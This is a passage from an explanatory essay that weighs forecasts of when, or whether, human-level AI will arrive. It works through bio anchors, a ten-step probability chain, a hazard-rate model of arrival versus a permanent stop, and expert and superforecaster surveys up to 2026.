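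*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* replies that this gives Cotra too much credit, because the hard part was estimating how much compute AGI needs and she got that seriously wrong. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, now estimates the required compute from the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete instead of from comparisons with the brain. Cotra's more recent forecasts have also underestimated the pace of progress. In Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026), she wrote that her January predictions about software engineering felt "much too conservative" within a couple of months.

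Faster growth shortens the wait but has much less effect on the probability of "never". Going from the 10²³ operations that trained GPT-3 to 10³⁵ takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold annual growth and 12 years at 10.7-fold. But if the trends stop at 10³⁵, an AI that needs 10⁴¹ operations stays out of reach at either rate. Fast progress in algorithms reduces the chance of "never" only if it is also evidence that algorithms can improve more in total.

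Two of the anchors may already have failed. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records used 5 × 10²⁶ operations in 2025. Algorithms improved threefold a year over the previous five years, so that run was worth about 10²⁹ operations by 2020 standards. That is ten times the typical requirement on the first anchor, yet AI hasn't yet had an effect like the Industrial Revolution's. Alexander thinks the second anchor has failed too, because AI systems can already do most tasks that take people seconds. If both are wrong, the weight on the last row rises from 10% to 10 ÷ 80, or 12.5%, so as with Davidson's prior, the failures so far barely change the forecaster's starting number.

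### A chain of ten conditions

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders use a method that produces much lower probabilities. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was an engineer at OpenAI with a doctorate in semiconductor physics. They list ten things that must all happen before AGI can do nearly all valuable work for less than $25 an hour, estimate the probability of each given the ones before it, and multiply the probabilities together.

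| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| They find a way for AGI to learn faster than people | 40% | 24% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Companies make cheap, capable robots in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
| Production of chips and electricity expands massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
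| AI itself doesn't cause a derailing delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| War doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Severe depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

The five technical steps do most of the work, with a product of about 1%. Avoiding all five derailments has a probability of 38%.

The lowest figure, 16% for cost, comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that the brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations a second and that computers are about five orders of magnitude less efficient. They expect better hardware to make up two of the five, so AGI would be cheap enough only if it required about a thousandth of the brain's computation or less. They are 80% sure that the computation AGI requires is within four orders of magnitude of the brain's. If their uncertainty follows a bell curve, the chance that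 AGI requires a thousandth or less is about 17%, close to the published figure.

That estimate of the brain's computation is above the range of 10¹² to 10¹⁸ operations a second that Carlsmith found most methods give. With 10¹⁵ operations a second, the same calculation puts the chance of affordable AGI at about 79%. Changing this one disputed number raises the final answer from 0.4% to 2%, which is still low because of the nine other steps.

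### Whether the steps belong in a chain

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a method which multiplies ten probabilities is "almost fated to produce low odds". An average of 58% per step multiplies out to 0.4%, and a forecaster needs an average of about 80% to get above 10%. They consider two ways this could be unfair.

First, the steps may depend on each other. Suppose AI is equally likely to be easy, so that each of five technical steps has a 90% chance of success, or hard, so that each has a 20% chance. Each step on its own then has a 55% chance, and multiplying the five together gives 5%. The correct answer is the average of 0.9⁵ and 0.2⁵, which is about 30%. The product is too low because success at the first step is evidence that AI is easy, which should raise the estimates for the other steps. If the first step succeeds, for example, the estimate for the second should rise from 55%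 to 77%.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders say they adjusted for this. In a world that has already invented AGI, they expect companies to build chip factories and power plants much faster than they would otherwise. They also expect a higher risk of war and regulation, since other governments would feel threatened and workers would fear for their jobs. These adjustments are sensible, but it is hard to tell whether they are large enough. If researchers had algorithms for AGI and a way to train it faster than people learn, they could put many artificial engineers to work on making it cheaper, so 16% looks low for the third step.

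The second possible error is to leave out other routes to the same result. The forecasters reply that their steps are general enough to cover any likely design. But a system could learn a job more slowly than a person does and still replace millions of people, because its owner could train it once and then copy it. Their definition also requires robots, but AGI that did only office work would be transformative by most standards.

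### The ten steps in 2026

None of the ten steps has been settled in the three years since, but several look more likely. Companies are making the investment that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought they might hesitate to make. Alexander noted in February that AI systems were completing software tasks that take people hours. Fast learning is still difficult in jobs where a computer can't check the answers, and robots are still clumsy.

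No derailment has happened either. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders feared that a war over Taiwan would cut off the supply of chips, but that hasn't happened. Governments have relied mainly on voluntary agreements, and OpenAI's training pauses were short. If the risk of derailment were spread evenly over the twenty years to 2043, three years without one would raise the chance of avoiding it from 38% to 44%. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expect most of the danger to come when AGI is close, so those three years are only weak evidence that derailment will be avoided.

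Someone impressed by recent progress might now put the five technical steps at 80%, 60%, 50%, 60% and 70%. With a 44% chance of avoiding the derailments, the product is 4.4%. These numbers are only illustrative, but their product is eleven times the original result, even though no single estimate is more than about three times as high as before. Anyone who finds 4.4% absurdly low probably rejects the method of multiplying a chain of steps.

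Whatever the right probability of AGI by 2043, the remainder includes later arrival as well as "never". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders think AGI is possible and even likely, and they give substantially higher odds for later dates. Most of their steps are hard because of the deadline. A chip factory that isn't ready in 2043 may be ready in 2050, and a depression that delays progress will eventually end.

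A forecaster could use the chain to estimate "never" by asking whether each step will *ever* happen, but this would be a poor use of the method because it exaggerates the chance of failure. With 95% for each technical step and 99% for avoiding each kind of permanent derailment, the product is 74%, leaving 26% for "never". The calculation counts only one attempt at each step, though over centuries people can retry a failed step or find a way around it. The longer the period, the greater the exaggeration.

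### A race between arrival and a permanent stop

The simplest model that gives an actual probability of "never" treats the future as a race. Each year there is a chance *a* that human-level AI arrives and a chance *s* that something permanently ends the possibility, such as extinction or a collapse from which nobody recovers. These are hazard rates, meaning that each is the chance for a year given that neither event has happened yet. In most years neither happens and the race goes on. Those years only postpone the result, so what matters is which event is more likely in the year that decides it:

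probability of never = *s* ÷ (*a* + *s*)

If *s* is 0.3% and *a* is 3%, the probability of "never" is 0.3 ÷ 3.3, or about 9%. If *a* is only 0.5%, it is 0.3 ÷ 0.8, or 37.5%.

| Yearly chance of a permanent stop | Arrival chance 0.5% a year | Arrival chance 3% a year | Arrival chance 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.2% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| 0.03% | 5.7% | 1.0% | 0.3% |
| 0.3% | 37.5% | 9.1% | 2.9% |
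| 1% | 66.7% | 25% | 9.1% |

In the worked example, the arrival rate determines how the result changes because it is the only input that varies. But the formula depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so halving *a* has the same effect as doubling *s*. The more important input is therefore the one with the wider range of plausible values, measured as a multiple. For many people that will be *s*. A yearly chance of 0.3% comes to about 26% a century, which is very high for something that has to be permanent. MacAskill's estimates of an unrecovered collapse are around 1 in 1,000 this century, or roughly 0.001% a year. Extinction from other causes would add to that, but it would have to add a great deal to reach 0.3%.

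In the formula, delay is also connected to "never", because a later arrival leaves more time for something to go permanently wrong. Good evidence that AI will be slow to arrive is therefore some evidence that it will never arrive. How much depends on *s*, and if there is no risk of a permanent stop, slowness alone adds none.

Averaging the inputs first gives the wrong answer. A forecaster who thinks the arrival chance is equally likely to be 3% or 0.5% should average the two results, 9.1% and 37.5%, to get about 23%. Putting the average rate of 1.75% into the formula gives only 15%. If there is also a chance *q* that human-level AI is impossible, or needs more than technology will ever provide, then "never" is certain in that case, and the total is:

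*q* + (1 − *q*) × *s* ÷ (*a* + *s*)

With *q* at 10%, *s* at 0.3% and *a* at 3%, this comes to about 18%, more than half of which is the 10% the forecaster assumed.

Real hazard rates don't stay constant. If Todd is right that AI will arrive soon or much later, *a* is high now and will fall. Suppose it is 6% a year for ten years and 0.5% a year after that, with *s* at 0.3% throughout. The chance that neither event happens in the first ten years is then 52%, and the overall probability of "never" is about 22%.

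Davidson's prior also has a falling rate, since each year of failure makes success the next year slightly less likely. The yearly chance of success was 1/300 in 1956 and is now about 1/370. With a 12% chance that AGI is impossible and a 0.3% yearly chance of a permanent stop, the probability of "never" is about 66%. If the yearly chance of a stop is 0.001% instead, the probability is about 14%. Davidson's framework has no input for the risk of a permanent stop, so a forecaster has to estimate it separately to choose between 66% and 14%.

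## How the case compares with forecasts of human-level AI around 2050

People who expect human-level AI around 2050 rely mainly on extrapolations from computer hardware and, more recently, on surveys in which experts give dates. The first median from Cotra's model was also near 2050, but most of the surveyed experts gave a personal judgement instead of building a model. Their answers conflict with the case for "never" less than they seem to, because respondents in the best-known surveys had to assume that nothing would seriously disrupt research.

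### Extrapolating from hardware

In a 1998 essay, the roboticist Hans Moravec estimated the brain's computing power from the retina, one of the best-understood parts of the nervous system. By his estimate, the retina detects about a million edges and movements ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina would take 10⁹ instructions a second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching it would take 10¹⁴ instructions a second. Moravec expected cheap computers to reach that speed in the 2020s. He later wrote in *Scientific American* that robots with that much computing power would start to rival human intelligence by 2050.

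Kurzweil used a higher figure, 10¹⁶ calculations a second, and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing power by about 2020. He predicted that a machine would pass for a person in conversation by 2029 and that the singularity would follow in 2045.

Moravec's hardware forecast has held up fairly well. NVIDIA's B200 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second and sells for about $35,000, so $1,000 buys about 6 × 10¹³ operations a second. That is a little short of Moravec's figure and more than a hundred times short of Kurzweil's. But these forecasts cover only when the hardware will be powerful enough. Moravec allowed another two or three decades for the robots themselves, and the hardware trend can't be used to check that estimate.

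### The AI Impacts surveys

The date people now quote most often comes from an October 2023 survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They received answers from 2,778 researchers who had published at six leading AI venues, 15% of those they contacted. Taken together, the 1,714 who answered the question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) gave it a 10% chance of arriving by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

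The survey asked 774 researchers about the "full automation of labour" instead, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of this by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations are made up of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every job. Grace and colleagues don't know why the 50% dates for the two questions are 69 years apart. One possible reason is that the second group first had to consider four particular occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, and then name one that they expected to be among the last to be automated. This may have brought obstacles to mind that the question about "every task" did not.

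Another change of wording made a large difference. Respondents asked to name the year when HLMI would have an even chance of existing put it about 17 years away, while the answers of those asked for its probability by each of several fixed years implied 34 years.

Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, pooled the questions about tasks and occupations and took the median answer. His analysis puts the chance of human-level AI at 20% by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The middle half of respondents gave answers from 1% to 60% for 2048. Six of the seven papers he looked at that cited either of the survey's two headline dates gave only the earlier one, which may be why 2047 is so much better known than 2116.

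AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published it in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. About 10% of those invited replied. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the date for HLMI moved earlier, to 2042, and the date for full automation to 2098. The sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at these venues. But *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that surveys of AI researchers may include too many people who are optimistic about their own field.

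### How many experts answered "never"

Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, let respondents answer "never". In 2012 and 2013 they invited 549 people from four groups, including conference participants and the most cited authors in AI, and 170 replied. They too used the term HLMI, but they set a much lower standard for it, a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. The median dates were 2022 for a 10% chance of HLMI, 2040 for 50% and 2075 for 90%.

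Two people ticked "never" for the 10% chance of HLMI, seven for the 50% chance and 28 for the 90% chance. Someone who ticks "never" at 90% believes that the probability will never get that high. This implies at least a 10% chance that HLMI will never exist, but not necessarily certainty. A tick at 50% implies at least a 50% chance that it will never exist, and a tick at 10% implies at least a 90% chance.

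If everyone answered consistently, these ticks put limits on the group's average probability of "never":

| Respondents | Lowest probability of "never" | Highest probability of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 100% |
| 5 | 50% | 90% |
| 21 | 10% | 50% |
| 142 | 0% | 10% |
| Average of all 170 | 4% | 18% |

Müller and Bostrom excluded "never" answers when they calculated the median dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). This hardly affected the median of 2040 for a 50% chance of HLMI. But one in six answers for a 90% chance was "never", so the median of 2075 reflects only people who thought HLMI would become that likely at some point.

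Some answers were also odd. In a list of research approaches, about 30 respondents (17.8%) ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim", but at most seven of them can have ticked "never" at the 50% mark. The others must have named a year or misunderstood one of the questions.

At a 2006 conference for the fiftieth anniversary of AI research, the organisers asked when machines would be able to simulate learning and "every other aspect of human intelligence". According to figures obtained by Müller and Bostrom, 41% of the 123 respondents said never and another 41% said more than fifty years. The share who said never was about ten times the share in 2012, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. "Every aspect" might include things like emotions, which a machine could lack and still do most jobs, and the 2006 respondents could choose only one answer.

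Respondents to the AI Impacts surveys entered their dates as numbers, so anyone who thought full automation would never be feasible could express that only by entering an enormous number, and a few seem to have done so. Adamczewski found that the median respondent expected an even chance of full automation after 70 years, but the mean was 784,000 years. He also found that the probabilities implied by respondents' forecasts for 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty. The survey's 50% date for full automation is therefore partly an average of two opposed views, and few respondents may consider it the most likely date.

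### What the surveys told people to assume

AI Impacts' 2022 survey told respondents to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption" before they answered the question about HLMI. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022), AI Impacts' report on the survey, points out that all its HLMI dates depend on this assumption. Müller and Bostrom's question contained almost the same words. So did a smaller survey from 2011 with a median of 2050, which asked people to assume that no global catastrophe would halt progress.

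The assumption rules out a war or collapse that ends research. It probably also rules out Hanson's pause, though some respondents might not consider a slow fall in population a disruption. It is unclear whether it rules out a ban on AI alone. The instruction to think of feasibility already excludes a deliberate choice not to build HLMI. The only remaining possibilities are that human-level AI is impossible, or that people keep trying but never find the ideas or resources.

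A person could therefore accept the date of 2047 and still think that human-level AI will probably never exist, if she expected civilisation to collapse permanently in the 2030s. A 10% chance of a disruption that prevents HLMI until after 2047 would lower the 50% chance of HLMI by that year to 45%. Only a permanent disruption would raise the chance that HLMI never arrives, and by MacAskill's figures the chance of an unrecovered collapse this century is around 1 in 1,000. For anyone who accepts a number that low, assuming no disruption makes little difference to the chance that HLMI never arrives.

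The question about full automation didn't include the assumption that there would be no major disruption, but that probably explains little of the 69-year gap. By 2051, the forecast probability is 20% for full automation and a little over 50% for HLMI, so disruption would have to block automation in about 60% of possible futures to account for the difference. By 2110, the probabilities are 50% and 80%, and the same calculation gives only 37.5%. For disruption to explain both differences, respondents would have to expect a disaster very soon and then, in many cases, a recovery.

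### The 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, runs a panel that regularly answers questions about AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes 339 experts from AI companies, universities and policy organisations, alongside a group of superforecasters. The latest figures on AGI come from the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a survey run from 20 April to 11 May 2026.

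The panel defines AGI as a commercially available system that can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system can cost up to five times as much to run as human labour and still qualify. This definition sets a higher bar for skill than most, but it leaves out physical work and allows a cost that the definition of HLMI would not.

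The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists, and when this would happen if it did. The median expert gave 80% for the first question and 2050 for the second, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The institute did not tell the experts to assume that science would continue undisturbed.

The date of 2050 applies only to the futures in which AGI arrives this century. To get the overall chance by 2050, a reader has to multiply by the chance of being in one of those futures:

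0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

| Year | Chance of AGI by then, if it arrives before 2100 | Overall chance of AGI by then |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The experts' figures put the overall chance of AGI by 2050 below 50%. It reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which is around 2057 or 2058 if the conditional chance rises steadily between 2050 and 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047, so their overall chance by that year is 40%.

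These results are approximate because the median answers to two questions may come from different people. Suppose three experts put the chance of AGI before 2100 at 100%, 80% and 20%, and its chance by 2050, if it arrives this century, at 30%, 90% and 50%. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own chances of AGI by 2050 are 30%, 72% and 10%, with a median of 30%. Large disagreements make such errors more likely, and differences between experts account for about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts.

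### What is in the other 20%

The remaining 20% covers AGI that arrives after 2100, AGI that never arrives, and AGI that exists but that most of the panel doesn't recognize as AGI, perhaps because it still does badly in one unusual occupation. On these figures, the probability that AGI as the panel defines it never arrives is at most 20% and could be close to zero. The probability that human-level AI never arrives could be higher, since machines might take over office work but never master physical work.

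We can't tell from the dates how much of the 20% is for "never". If none of it is, the yearly chance of AGI, given that it hasn't arrived yet, averages about 2.7% between 2050 and 2065 and about 2.0% for the rest of the century. If 12 of the 20 points are for "never", the yearly chance in the futures where AGI is attainable is about 3.6% in both periods. The first reading suits someone who expects progress to get harder, and the second suits someone who expects a steady chance of success.

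### From early to late

Fewer than one in five people at the 2006 conference expected machines to match every aspect of human intelligence within fifty years, or by 2056. A forecast of 2050 was considered optimistic then, but it is now later than most dates forecasters give.

Grace and colleagues report that the median prediction for AGI on Metaculus, a forecasting website, fell from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* warns that Metaculus seems to attract forecasters with an unusual interest in AI. Metaculus's definition of AGI includes robotics but not the ability to work on long projects.

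In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Alexander gives AI that could do 90% of knowledge jobs a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, 50% by 2034 and 75% by 2045. He thinks dates after 2045 are possible mainly because he may be "fundamentally wrong about everything". He gives more specific reasons for expecting a somewhat later date: AI might be unable to keep learning from experience as people do, there might be too little training data from the most able people, or a shortage of compute around 2028 might slow progress more than he expects.

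In a poll of 103 researchers that the publication Cybernews ran in the first nine days of October 2026, only four (3.9%) said that nobody can build AGI, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). The poll defined AGI as a system that matches a well-trained person across a wide range of intellectual tasks, including ones it hadn't trained for. Another 22.3% said it already exists, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years. The poll is small and its definition is loose, so these dates aren't comparable with those for HLMI.

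More sceptics doubt the present methods than believe human-level AI will never be reached. In the same poll, 52.4% said that AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough. In a 2025 survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The AI researcher Yann LeCun still called language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in September 2026, according to Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence*. He is working on other designs that he hopes will do better, so his view does not support the claim that human-level AI will never be reached.

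AGI could need a breakthrough and still arrive soon. In the Cybernews poll, 68 of the 103 researchers said that AGI already existed or would arrive within five years, and 54 said it needed a breakthrough, so at least 19 said both. Some of them may have been inconsistent, but others presumably expect the breakthrough soon. Dettmers, and Landgrebe and Smith, are among the few sceptics who predict that human-level AI will never arrive.

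### What the record shows

Forecasters have often underestimated AI progress. In April 2024, a widely read annual review still placed AI behind people in competition-level mathematics. Three months later, a Google DeepMind system reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in July 2025 AI systems reached gold. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters had put the chance of a gold medal at 2.3% and experts in the field had put it at 8.6%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute (2025).

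The 2026 survey asked a panel of experts to forecast METR's time horizon for software tasks, measured at 80% reliability. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which scored 3.1 hours.

Experts also gave the 80% horizon an even chance of reaching eight hours by 2030, and superforecasters gave it an even chance by 2028. Growing from 3.1 hours to eight takes fewer than one and a half doublings. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the average doubling time of the 50% horizon since 2019 at 196 days. If the 80% horizon grew at that rate, it would reach eight hours early in 2027. The Forecasting Research Institute says in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that recent benchmark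 results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

Experts haven't always been too cautious, though. AI Impacts asked about the same 18 tasks more than once between 2016 and 2023, and the expected dates for 15 of them moved later. Yet researchers' expected date for machines that could do everything moved earlier over the same period. That change may reflect a shift in mood more than a careful assessment of what remained to be done.

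Reliability is better evidence for the sceptics. METR put the 50% horizon of the same early version of Mythos at 16 hours or more, at least five times its 80% horizon. A person who could do a 16-hour job could normally be relied on to do a three-hour one. METR's tasks are also all software tasks that a computer can score, so the horizon is a weak guide to performance in jobs where nobody can quickly check the work.

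Slow adoption is a separate matter from what machines can do. Alexander estimates an even chance that AI will take more than ten years to go from being able to do 90% of knowledge jobs to actually doing half of them. He notes that personal computers took about twenty years to spread to most jobs after becoming invaluable for them. Surveys about feasibility don't measure this delay, and low use of AI in offices is weak evidence about whether human-level AI is possible. Slow adoption could still delay human-level AI by leaving companies less income to spend on more compute.

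### Where the two cases part

Someone who expects human-level AI around 2050 can accept most of the premises in the case for "never". They can agree that current chips are approaching their limits, that spending can't keep growing as fast after about 2030, that ideas are getting harder to find, and even that language models will never be enough. A date of 2050 is still possible if there is enough progress left and society continues to function for a few more decades.

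A forecaster who expects human-level AI by 2050 has to believe that people can achieve what it requires in the next 24 years, even if growth in compute slows for most of that time. A sceptic who says "never" has to believe either that people won't achieve it however long they work, or that something will permanently stop them first. The second possibility is less likely if human-level AI could be reached by 2050, because there would be little time for a permanent stop to happen.

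Suppose a forecaster begins with a 15% probability that some barrier makes human-level AI unattainable. She divides the path to human-level AI into ten milestones, and thinks the barrier, if there is one, is equally likely to come just before any of them. Each milestone that researchers pass rules out a tenth of the ways they could have failed. If six are behind them, the probability that the barrier lies ahead is:

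(0.15 × 0.4) ÷ (0.15 × 0.4 + 0.85) ≈ 0.066

| Milestones passed | Barrier equally likely before any milestone | Barrier always before the last milestone |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15% | 15% |
| 3 | 11% | 15% |
| 6 | 6.6% | 15% |
| 9 | 1.7% | 15% |

In the right-hand column, she believes that any barrier would come just before the end, so progress on the first nine milestones gives her no evidence about it, however quick that progress was. In both columns, what she can conclude depends on how many milestones researchers have passed and where the barrier might have been. The speed of progress affects only how soon she can conclude it.

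Rapid progress has weakened some sceptical arguments much more than others. Language models that hold conversations count heavily against Landgrebe and Smith's argument, for example. Progress has done much less to weaken the argument that AI will struggle with physical skill, or with learning on the job for years as people do.

Between 2022 and 2026, superforecasters seem to have roughly doubled their probability of AGI by mid-century, while the probability they left for after 2100 or never fell only from about 25% to 20%. In the 2022 tournament that Hadshar analysed, they gave a 20.5% chance that Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2050, and about a 75% chance by 2100. In 2026, after four years of faster progress than they had expected, their answers implied a 40% chance by 2047 and an 80% chance by 2100. The two questions used different tests for AGI, so the comparison is loose.
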